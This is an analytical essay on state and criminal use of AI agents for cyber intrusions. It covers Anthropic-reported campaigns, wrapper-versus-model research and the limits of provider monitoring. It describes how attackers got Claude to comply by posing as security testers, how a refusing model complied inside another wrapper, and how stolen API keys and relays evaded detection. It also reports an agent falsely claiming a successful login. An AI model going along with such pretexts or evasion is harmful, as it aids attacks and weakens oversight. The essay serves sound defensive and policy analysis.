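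Team Cymru suggests the reward programme may exist so that the Chinese state can collect unknown flaws before anyone publishes them. If so, a researcher can help Chinese intelligence without taking orders from it. The Changsha group could have passed on its discoveries this way, although Anthropic does not say that it did.

The developer's ties would reveal little about the attackers in any case, because anyone could download CyberStrikeAI. Chinese-speaking users clearly adopted it early, since 16 of the 21 servers that Team Cymru saw running it in January and February 2026 were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. But the FortiGate attacker's server was in Switzerland, and according to Cyberwarzone, the attacker spoke Russian and wanted money.

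*日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site TECH+, notes that the three operations against Japan all left Chinese-language traces. TrendAI found no evidence that they shared an operator. The CyberStrikeAI user also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Those targets would interest Chinese-speaking criminals as well as Chinese intelligence, and the published evidence gives no good reason to call that user state-sponsored.

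Such tools have also become common. *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that investigators had found about 1,000 such servers since October, most of them hosting ARTEX or similar tools.

### China's accusation over the Asian Winter Games

Chinese authorities, as well as Western companies, have made accusations in this field. On 15 April 2025, police in Harbin, in north-eastern China, said they were looking for three people they accused of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games in February. The police called them operatives of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and offered a reward for information, but did not say how much (Ali, 2025, *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games*).

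The alleged targets included the systems for registering athletes and managing their arrival, as well as energy, transport and defence research organisations in the surrounding province. Police also said the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved, but did not explain how.

The claim about AI agents came from Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese security company that took part in the investigation. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports his account. Zhou said the attackers had combined large AI models with agents to create many "digital hackers", which examined targets, planned operations and wrote tools faster than people could. He based this on an analysis of the attack code and said AI had clearly generated some of it.

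Zhou did not name a model, and the article includes no code, logs or technical traces. Even if he was right about who wrote the code, that would not show that an agent had run the attack. His company also counted 270,000 attacks on the Games, but companies often count each automated probe as an attack, and Cui does not say how many the company blamed on the NSA.

It was unclear whether the three people China named worked for the American government, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games*. Fortune (2025) reported that the American embassy in Beijing did not immediately respond either. Intelligence agencies rarely discuss such accusations, so the silence is not an admission. The Record also reports that China typically publishes no technical details with its hacking claims, which makes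 outsiders doubt them, though this time it went further than usual by naming individuals.

The NSA may well spy on Chinese networks. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had broken into the systems of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Why it would attack a regional sports event is less obvious. Fortune suggested that the NSA might have expected China to relax some internet controls during the Games.

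If Zhou's account is accurate, a state used AI agents in an attack about seven months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence in either case, but Anthropic had its own model's logs, while Zhou described only an analysis of the attackers' code. The reports on the Games also do not describe in detail what any agent did, so they do not establish that the NSA used one.

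## What the wrapper contributed and what the model contributed

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that a state can get an operational military capability from a wrapper alone. That conclusion contains three claims:

- The hackers did not need to change a model's weights.
- The wrapper supplied the capability, and the model did not.
- The result was a military capability.

Only the claim about weights is well supported. Experiments show that the wrapper and the model depend heavily on each other. The published cases involve spying and theft, which count as military only under a broad definition.

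### No change to the weights

None of the published accounts of LAMEHUG, GTG-2002, GTG-1002 or GTG-20006 mentions fine-tuning. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so the hackers who used Claude had no copy to alter. LAMEHUG's developers could have downloaded and retrained the Qwen model it used, but the malware called the standard version.

These groups apparently did not fine-tune the models to add hacking knowledge or to stop them refusing requests. General training had already given the models enough hacking knowledge, and GTG-1002 and GTG-2002 got Claude to comply by posing as security testers.

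Developers, however, change the weights with each new Claude or GPT model, often by training it to write better code and use tools more reliably. Hackers get those improvements along with every other customer. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could also fine-tune it without outsiders knowing, so the lack of reported cases of hackers fine-tuning models does not show that nobody does it.

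### One model in different wrappers

The best evidence of the wrapper's contribution comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. They built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines and had Claude Sonnet 4 attack them using two wrappers. One gave the model little more than a command line and instructions that an expert had helped to write. The other, also called Incalmo, let the model choose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and left the details to specialised software.

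Sonnet 4 had five tries at each of the 40 networks, and the researchers counted a network as a success if any try captured at least one important machine or file. The model succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with the command line.

Changing the model mattered much less than adding Incalmo. The researchers tested ten models with Incalmo, each on ten of the networks, and every model succeeded on six to nine. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 stole the data from every database with Incalmo's help, while the larger Sonnet 4 stole only one file without it. Singer and colleagues concluded that the choice of model was not critical.

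Incalmo contains a good deal of human hacking knowledge. When the model sent an instruction to move to a machine with a known flaw, Incalmo looked up a matching exploit in its library and ran it. When the researchers replaced all five pieces of specialised software with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which then had to generate the commands itself, the system failed on all three networks they tested. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones.

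A library of attacks was also not enough without a model. The researchers tested Caldera, a free attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it largely failed on the ten networks they tried.

Incalmo did much worse on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study that Coates cited to Congress, tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Incalmo, using GPT-5, stalled during reconnaissance because its task plan was too rigid, and it found nothing. The researchers' own wrapper, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to sub-agents, keeps notes and checks reported flaws before submitting them.

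The study scored each participant on the difficulty and seriousness of the flaws they found. The table gives the agents' scores. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4, with a median of 59.

| Wrapper | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
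| CyAgent, a simpler research agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |

GPT-5 scored almost three times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, which shows how much a wrapper can add. The table also suggests that the value of a better model depends on the wrapper, so neither can be given a fixed share of the credit. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent added about 4 points, while replacing it with the mixture of models in ARTEMIS added 42. The replacements differed, and each agent had only one scored run, so the exact figures could easily shift.

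The wrapper also affected whether a model would take part. Claude Code refused the assignment, but the same underlying Claude model did not refuse when run through ARTEMIS.

On short puzzles, the wrapper made little difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of a standard set of security challenges in the ARTEMIS wrapper and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Scores in CyAgent ranged from 22.5% to 55% depending on the model. A puzzle on one machine mostly tests what the model knows, but an intrusion that lasts for hours also requires keeping track of dozens of leads, which a wrapper can do.

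### Whether better models need less of a wrapper

Anthropic later repeated the Equifax simulation with a newer model. With only standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had given up without finding the target network, though it could steal all the data with Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with standard tools alone in two of five tries, recognising the 2017 flaw and writing a working exploit without looking anything up. The newer model could do some of the work that Sonnet 3.5 had needed Incalmo for, but on five of the nine simulated networks Anthropic tested, it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

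More recent models have gone further with very little code around them. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line wrapper, between a third and a fifteenth the size of the core code in three comparable systems. Happe and Cito tested it on a public practice network of Windows servers divided into three domains, each with its own accounts and administrators. Claude Opus 4.7 and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in three of five runs. Happe and Cito argue that the capability comes from the models, because the wrapper does so little. They also report that simpler wrappers have gradually replaced complicated ones in this field.

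The wrapper was simple, but its planner kept a list of tasks and gave them one at a time to a fresh copy of the model. A more basic wrapper got a foothold on the same network but could not carry out the later stages.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared models released over time, using a deliberately simple wrapper and limiting how much text each model may process. AISI estimates that, with this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Because the restrictions were the same, an improvement this large must come mainly from the model.

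AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The updated Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Anthropic has found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, so these results show how much a model can contribute, not what the known groups had available.

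Some researchers doubt that better models will make wrappers unnecessary. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 28 systems and tested five. They found that some failures come from missing tools and poor instructions, which programmers can easily fix, but that agents built on many different models misjudge how hard a task is and waste effort on dead ends. An agent with a wrapper that estimates difficulty took over four of the five machines on the practice network that Happe and Cito also used, compared with two for earlier systems. Happe and Cito's result a few months later suggests that newer models have narrowed this gap, at least on that network, though the two studies measured success differently.

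Research on other kinds of work is also divided. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested agents on general research tasks and found that changing the wrapper could shift one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the wrapper, but Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from structured wrappers on harder tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming, instead attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the wrapper and 2.7% to the model. Task difficulty accounted for most of the variation it could explain. The wrapper mainly affected the cost, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in one wrapper as in another.

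These results are compatible if the programming test compared three competent wrappers, while Starace's included some that were poorly suited to the tasks. A competent wrapper may be easy to get, since anyone can download one, and refining it further may help little on tasks that the model already handles well. Better planning and record-keeping can still determine whether the model succeeds on tasks at the limit of its ability.

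As models improve, hackers therefore seem to need less of a wrapper for any particular attack, but they can use a more elaborate one to attempt something harder. Some parts of a wrapper will remain useful however good the model is. A spy agency that runs 30 operations at once needs a record of each one and may still want to approve the riskiest steps.

### The wrapper and the model in the real cases

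LAMEHUG is a poor example of what a wrapper or a model can contribute, because its wrapper was very simple and the hackers could have managed without the model.

GTG-2002 is stronger evidence that the model was important. Unlike Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues stocked with exploits, Anthropic's Claude Code came with none, and the hacker added only about a page of instructions. The hacking knowledge had to come from the model, those instructions and the free tools on the computer.

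GTG-1002 had a far larger wrapper, and Anthropic concluded from the case that hacking capabilities increasingly come from the "orchestration of commodity resources" rather than technical innovation. But those resources included Claude, which had to find the flaws and write the exploits while the group's software kept the operation organised.

In the cases that matter most, the capability therefore came from the model as well as the wrapper. GTG-1002 could turn a general-purpose commercial model into an intrusion system by writing the wrapper itself. A state can do this without training a model or obtaining its weights. The same wrapper may also become more effective when the provider releases a better model, as ARTEMIS did after a change of models.

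### What the hackers had to supply themselves

The experiments give the attacker several things that a real group must find for itself. Happe and Cito's agent starts on a machine inside the target network, and AISI's simulations also begin after the first break-in. In the university study, participants received student accounts and a list of permitted targets, and the IT staff approved suspicious actions instead of blocking them as usual.

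In the real cases, people provided most of these things. GTG-1002 had many Claude accounts and a network to hide its traffic. GTG-20006 had its own malware, disposable servers and stolen administrator credentials for hotel Wi-Fi companies. Its operators also knew which drone suppliers were worth attacking. An agent can search public sources for companies that make drone parts, but a state may know from captured equipment or spies which part its army most needs to understand.

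Computing costs were probably a minor obstacle. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture of models, compared with the researchers' figure of $60 an hour for a professional tester. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who build the wrapper and check the results, which are likely a larger expense for an intelligence service.

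Skilled operators also know when to distrust the agent. In the university study, 45% of ARTEMIS's submissions with GPT-5 were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid submissions. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

### Measuring uplift

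Uplift is the difference between what a group achieved with AI and what it would have achieved without it. Anthropic considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. Nobody can observe the same campaign without AI, so uplift has to be estimated. The share of the work that a model did is a poor measure of uplift, because Claude might do 90% of a job that the group could have done without it, or 10% of a job that would otherwise have been impossible.

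Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on uplift in nine kinds of attack. Their estimate of annual harm multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 15%, the expected harm triples to $60 million, even though no group has learned a new kind of attack.

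Murray and colleagues use "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" for an increase in their chance of success, and "target uplift" for an increased ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. They estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased total risk in seven of their nine scenarios, and that neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. Nine experts estimated the effects for one scenario, and the estimates for the other eight came from language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

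The method also suits crime better than espionage because it measures harm as economic damage. The plans for a drone's vision system, for example, are hard to price because they might be worthless to Russia or might help it defeat thousands of drones.

The published state cases suggest volume uplift most clearly, since the agents worked on many targets and did the work of a team. Efficacy uplift is possible but unmeasured, because no company has compared a group's success rate before and after it adopted agents. There is little public evidence that agents let a state enter a network that its best human hackers could not. AISI also says its tests do not show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

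### Known techniques at greater speed

Agents have arguably given these groups no new capability. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, phishing and flaws that victims had failed to fix. A state with enough staff could already do all of this, so on this view the agents only save it money.

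Novelty is a poor test of hacking capability, because criminals have done enormous damage with techniques that others developed. Hughes and colleagues point out that new kinds of exploit rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts the work of academics, security companies and governments.

Speed can also decide whether a known technique works. The Equifax attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months. Anthropic warns that agents could shorten the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is used from months to hours. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, also expects automatic exploitation to be a major change. In one criminal case Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

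Scale has a similar effect. GTG-1002 got into roughly one in seven of its targets. If every attempt has that chance of success and the attempts are independent, a team that can attack only five organisations has a 54% chance of getting into at least one. With 30 organisations, the chance rises to 99%, even though the hackers are no more skilled.

Being able to attack many organisations helps most when any of them will do as a victim, which is often true for a thief or a spy interested in a whole industry. It helps much less when a commander wants to disable one air-defence system on a particular night, and repeated attempts against that system give its defenders more chances to notice. The commander needs a reliable attack on a single well-protected target more than a large number of attacks, and the public cases provide little evidence that agents can deliver such an attack.

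### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes". An agent that works alone can attack more victims at lower cost, but the damage also depends on who the victims are and what the hackers take. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a person directed every step.

More autonomous operations are not always more harmful. GTG-20006 left each targeting decision to a person, yet it stole drone technology during a war. The Changsha group's thirteen agents ran on a schedule with no person involved, but they collected publicly available documents. High autonomy and serious harm can also occur together. After suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

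A state may get its most valuable results from operations that are only partly automated, with agents doing the tedious work and its best people choosing the targets and handling the delicate steps. The 80 to 90% automation figure for GTG-1002 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the campaign was.

### Whether espionage is a military capability

The hackers in GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 used their systems against real organisations and, according to Anthropic, stole data, so those systems were operational in the ordinary sense. Whether they were also military depends partly on who ran them and partly on what they were for. The table compares the three main state cases.

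| Case | Service | Role of AI | Military connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | APT28, part of Russian military intelligence | Turned two fixed requests into commands | Targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector |
| GTG-20006 | Linked to Midnight Blizzard, which is thought to belong to Russia's civilian SVR | Agents rebuilt malware and carried out parts of intrusions | Stole drone technology and spied on officials in wartime |
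| GTG-1002 | "Chinese state-sponsored", with no service named | Agents did most of the hands-on work | None reported |

AI did the least in the only case attributed to a military service. The most automated campaign has not been attributed to a named service, though Klein's remarks pointed to a civilian one. No public case yet shows a military organisation running an agent inside a victim's network.

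Which intelligence service steals the material may matter less than how the material is used. If Russian engineers learn from the stolen development kit how to confuse a Ukrainian drone, the theft will have had a military effect even though civilian spies carried it out. Armed forces also have large intelligence branches, and few people would deny that a spy satellite is a military capability even though it only takes pictures.

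Nearly any information can be useful in a war. If stealing it always counts as a military capability, the term covers most industrial espionage and the peacetime theft of a ministry's email. States have long spied on one another in these ways without treating each theft as a military attack. A narrower definition would require the ability to disrupt or destroy something on a commander's orders.

None of the published state cases meets the narrower definition, because none describes an agent wiping a victim's computers, cutting off electricity or disabling a weapon. The nearest example in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a criminal case, in which hackers who broke into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic does not say that they did. CyberAv3ngers, the group that attacked water systems, used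 ChatGPT only for advice.

Agents might still prove useful for sabotage. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI helps most at three stages of an attack, including "impact", when attackers disrupt or destroy systems. Sabotage starts with the same kind of break-in as espionage, and a government could be keeping an agent's role in sabotage secret. The public evidence supports calling these systems an intelligence capability that can serve a war, but it does not show that anyone has used one as a weapon.

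## What the providers could and could not see

In the experiments on wrappers, researchers could inspect both the agent and the network it attacked. Nobody outside the hackers' own teams has had such a complete view of a real operation.

The table compares the main cases. "Tool results" are the output of an agent's commands, which reaches the provider because it passes back through the model.

| Case | Who saw it, and through what | How long it ran | What stayed hidden |
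|---|---|---|---|
| Five state groups, 2024 | Microsoft, through the hackers' servers; OpenAI, through their conversations | Not published | What the hackers did with the answers |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Ukrainian officials and security firms, through copies of the malware | Unknown | The token owners; the number of infected computers |
| Vietnam campaign, 2024–25 | Anthropic, through requests and reconnaissance results the hackers supplied | Nine months, though Anthropic may have noticed sooner | The victims' networks; the hackers' employer |
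| GTG-2002, 2025 | Anthropic, through requests and tool results | At least a month; more than three months in one press account | Which victims paid, if any |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic, through an automatic alarm, then requests, tool results, request rates and account details | Up to two weeks before detection, then ten days of investigation and bans | The victims' networks; the teams that took over the access |
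| GTG-20006, 2026 | Anthropic, through requests and tool results; Microsoft and ReliaQuest, through malware and hijacked Wi-Fi | At least five months, by Microsoft's dates | When the group began using Claude; whether it used other models |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Anthropic, through requests and tool results | Not published | Who employed the hackers, if anyone |
| GTG-50029, 2026 | Anthropic, through requests sent with stolen keys | A month | How many keys the hacker used; whether their owners noticed |
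| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, 2026 | TrendAI, through the hackers' servers | Not published | Which models ran the agents |

The durations measure different things. Nine months is the length of the whole Vietnam campaign, while five months is the shortest period that fits Microsoft's dates for the Russian group. GTG-1002 is the only case where a provider has said how long an attack went on before it noticed. Even then, Anthropic counted from the first attack it could confirm, so it may have missed an earlier one.

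Two weeks is fast for discovering spies, who sometimes stay in a network for years, but an agent can work much faster than that. Some of the criminal break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report took two to three hours. At that pace, a hacker working around the clock could finish more than a hundred in two weeks.

### What gave GTG-1002 away

Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Each request could pass for routine security work. However, a real penetration tester usually has one client and an agreed end date, while this group was targeting about 30 organisations in several countries. Anthropic has not published its detection rule, so it is unclear how much of this pattern its software detected.

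The requests also came faster than any person could type, which was another clue, though Anthropic does not say that their speed led it to detect the operation. Speed alone would be a poor sign of misuse, because a shop whose chatbot serves thousands of customers may send requests just as fast.

In some fields, one request can be enough to alert a provider to possible misuse. In May 2026, an automatic filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for such help, but defenders ask hacking questions every day, so a provider needs more context to tell an attack from a security test.

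A provider can also keep logs without reading them. Rep. Casar's office published a congressional letter to Anthropic about three security incidents during the company's tests of its models. The letter cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so stolen accounts and hidden identities cannot explain the delay.

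Outside tips remain important, as they were when OpenAI found its first hackers. Anthropic found two of the nine propaganda operations in its September 2026 report through such tips. One came from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries. The other came from OpenAI, about a Kenyan operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic does not say how it first noticed GTG-20006, the Changsha group or GTG-50029.

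### Where a provider's view ends

A provider sees only the requests that reach its own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If the group spread one operation across all three, each company would have seen only part of it. Google can partly fill the gaps with information from its investigations of break-ins, but most AI developers have no such second source. Companies can warn each other, but only after one of them notices something.

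Providers also see little of what happens on the victim's side. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could not see whether the victims noticed, or what the group's successors did with the access they inherited.

Hackers are more likely to report an error to a model than to tell it what their agency did with the stolen files. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a similar weapons case, in which a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and Anthropic could tell because the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. If the rocket had worked, the cell might have had no reason to ask anything.

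An account may also reveal little about who is using it. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to help write a grant application for poxvirus research. The account turned out to be a relay through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. An investigator who took them for one person would have attributed one customer's work to all the others.

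Providers can sometimes learn more about users from their conversations than from their account details. Three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and hid their internet addresses, but their operators repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Anthropic checked these statements against public information. Such statements can also be false, as when GTG-1002's operators posed as security testers. A group of Russian drone developers mentioned funding from the defence ministry, which Anthropic could not verify.

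Much of the planning happens before anyone uses a model. One Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that the planning had mostly taken place offline. In a hacking campaign, the planning that the provider cannot see would normally include the order from an intelligence agency, which would be the best evidence of state sponsorship. None of the published hacking cases includes such an order.

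Finally, a provider cannot monitor a model that someone else runs. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system uses models on local machines, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted the design work but did not affect the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences connected it to a private model on an internal network. Anthropic knew that the model existed but could not have read the requests sent to it.

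Models served by a third party can be almost as hard to monitor, as LAMEHUG's use of two intermediary companies suggested. The platform for life scientists sent its users' requests through a "zero data retention" service, which does not store the text. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to use Claude through partners that kept no records.

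### A month on stolen keys

A provider can at least close an account that a hacker has opened, but when the hacker uses a stolen API key, the account belongs to a legitimate customer. According to Anthropic, the thief can sell the key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their activity, because the requests appear in the provider's records under the owner's name.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker wrote a program that searched published software for keys that companies had left in it by mistake. Another part of the system spread the hacker's requests across the working keys, where they mixed with the owners' traffic.

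The hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic identified as targets. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some from minors. Anthropic puts the total at 12 to 26 gigabytes, which suggests it could not measure the theft precisely.

The hacker combined this material with tens of millions of records from other data leaks, including national health identifiers, to create a dark web service where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic says one person built all of it. Anthropic is the only source for these figures and names none of the victims, but the case plausibly shows what a capable hacker can do without opening an account.

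Anthropic does not explain how it eventually found the hacker. A provider could look for a change in how a customer uses its key, much as a bank looks for odd card payments. Requests sent at three in the morning about website flaws would stand out under an accounting firm's key, but much less under a security company's. Cancelling a key by mistake can shut down the owner's product until the owner installs a new key.

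Criminal groups have used stolen keys in the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took AI keys from companies they had hacked and used one for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain and continue an attack on a charity. A Russian-speaking extortionist, GTG-50020, stole keys for several providers' models from an AI company, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. The hacker's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed. The company also says that in all these cases the thieves took keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

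Some intruders get computing power without looking for a key. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which a hacker entered a company's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run models, which in effect made the company the hacker's provider.

The clearest evidence that a state group used stolen credentials to access a model comes from LAMEHUG, whose access tokens were probably stolen. There is no public evidence that GTG-1002 accessed a model this way.

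Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and replace each key when it stops working. The model's provider then sees the key's owner and perhaps the reseller's internet address, but not the customer. Resellers may also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

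Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations. An intelligence service that used a reseller to hide from an American provider could therefore expose its work to a criminal and to anyone who bought the records.

### The requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed on

Chinese AI companies also reached Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic, and three of them sent it their own users' conversations. Xiaomi replayed saved conversations to generate training data, apparently without using Claude's answers to serve its customers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools.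 Moonshot and DeepSeek also saved exchanges to train their own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation.

As a result, Anthropic received work that the users probably never meant to send to an American company. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities.

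DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from engineers building software for a Chinese police bureau.

Anthropic does not report any hacking by these users, so this is not another known case of a state cyber operation. But the findings suggest that a government that chooses a Chinese model to avoid American providers may still have its requests sent to one. It would have to run the model itself to be sure where its requests go.

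Anthropic is highly confident that it identified the right companies, but it has not published the forwarded requests or fully explained how it traced them. It competes with all three companies, so it would benefit if customers distrusted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the findings appeared alongside an American intelligence advisory naming six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the advisory's claims.

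Anthropic also could not rely on this source for long. It saw only the conversations that the three companies chose to send, and closing the accounts they used would also stop it from seeing those. A Chinese hacker's request might have reached Anthropic from an account in Singapore that belonged to neither the hacker nor the hacker's agency.

### Counting only the hackers who were caught

The table includes only cases that someone detected. They are useful for learning what hackers can do with AI, but not for estimating how many hackers use it this way.

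Suppose 100 state hackers reuse servers that security firms already know, and another 100 hide their tracks well. A provider catches 60 of the careless hackers and five of the careful ones. Of the 65 it catches, 92% are careless, although half of all the hackers are careful. The next year, the same 200 hackers are active, but the provider improves its detection and catches 20 of the careful ones along with 60 of the careless. The total rises to 80, and a reader might wrongly conclude that hacking had grown by almost a quarter.

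Companies then choose which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones for its September 2026 report, so routine cases, such as a state-sponsored hacker asking for help with a script, are probably underrepresented. The high share of automated operations in that report may not hold for all the hacking Anthropic detected, let alone the hacking it missed.

Detection times have a similar bias because they exist only for operations that someone noticed. GTG-1002's two weeks may be typical, or they may be short because the operation was unusually busy and so easier to spot. A group that sends only a few requests a day could still be operating undetected.

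The same caution applies to good news, such as the lack of detected hacking with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Their safeguards may well have driven hackers to weaker models, but that lack does not prove that they did.

ITPro reported that Hultquist assumes all hackers now use AI. That is a sensible assumption for defenders, who lose little if it is wrong, but it is not an estimate of how many hackers use AI. No company has published an estimate that includes the hackers it failed to detect.

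### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Providers could find more hackers by keeping more records, reading more conversations and checking more identities. Most of the people affected would be innocent.

If a provider had 10 million accounts and 100 of them belonged to state hackers, software that flagged 90% of the hackers and one in a thousand other customers would raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Employees who investigated them all would examine the conversations of more than 100 innocent customers for every hacker they found.

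In one broad search of this kind, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but most were ordinary civilian science that had come under scrutiny because of where the scientists worked.

The requests that Chinese companies relayed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages, as well as internal code and working passwords. Keeping conversations like these for longer gives a provider's investigators more to search, but it also makes the provider a more valuable target for hackers and increases the amount of data that governments can demand.

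Businesses buy zero-data-retention services partly to avoid that risk. Anthropic argues that providers need some data retention, along with checks on users and their institutions, to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. The argument also applies to hacking, since investigators cannot reconstruct a campaign if the provider did not keep the requests. But ending these services would expose every customer's confidential work to catch the few who abuse them.

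Identity checks are less intrusive than reading conversations. Anthropic can require them when an account shows signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail. The checks could also exclude a dissident hiding from one of those governments. They would do little against a hacker with a stolen key, because the key's owner may be a real company that can pass them.

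## What the cases mean for agreements limiting military AI

Two states could agree not to build AI for offensive cyber operations and let each other's inspectors visit their AI laboratories and data centres to examine model weights and training records. Even a two-party agreement could cover most advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading models.

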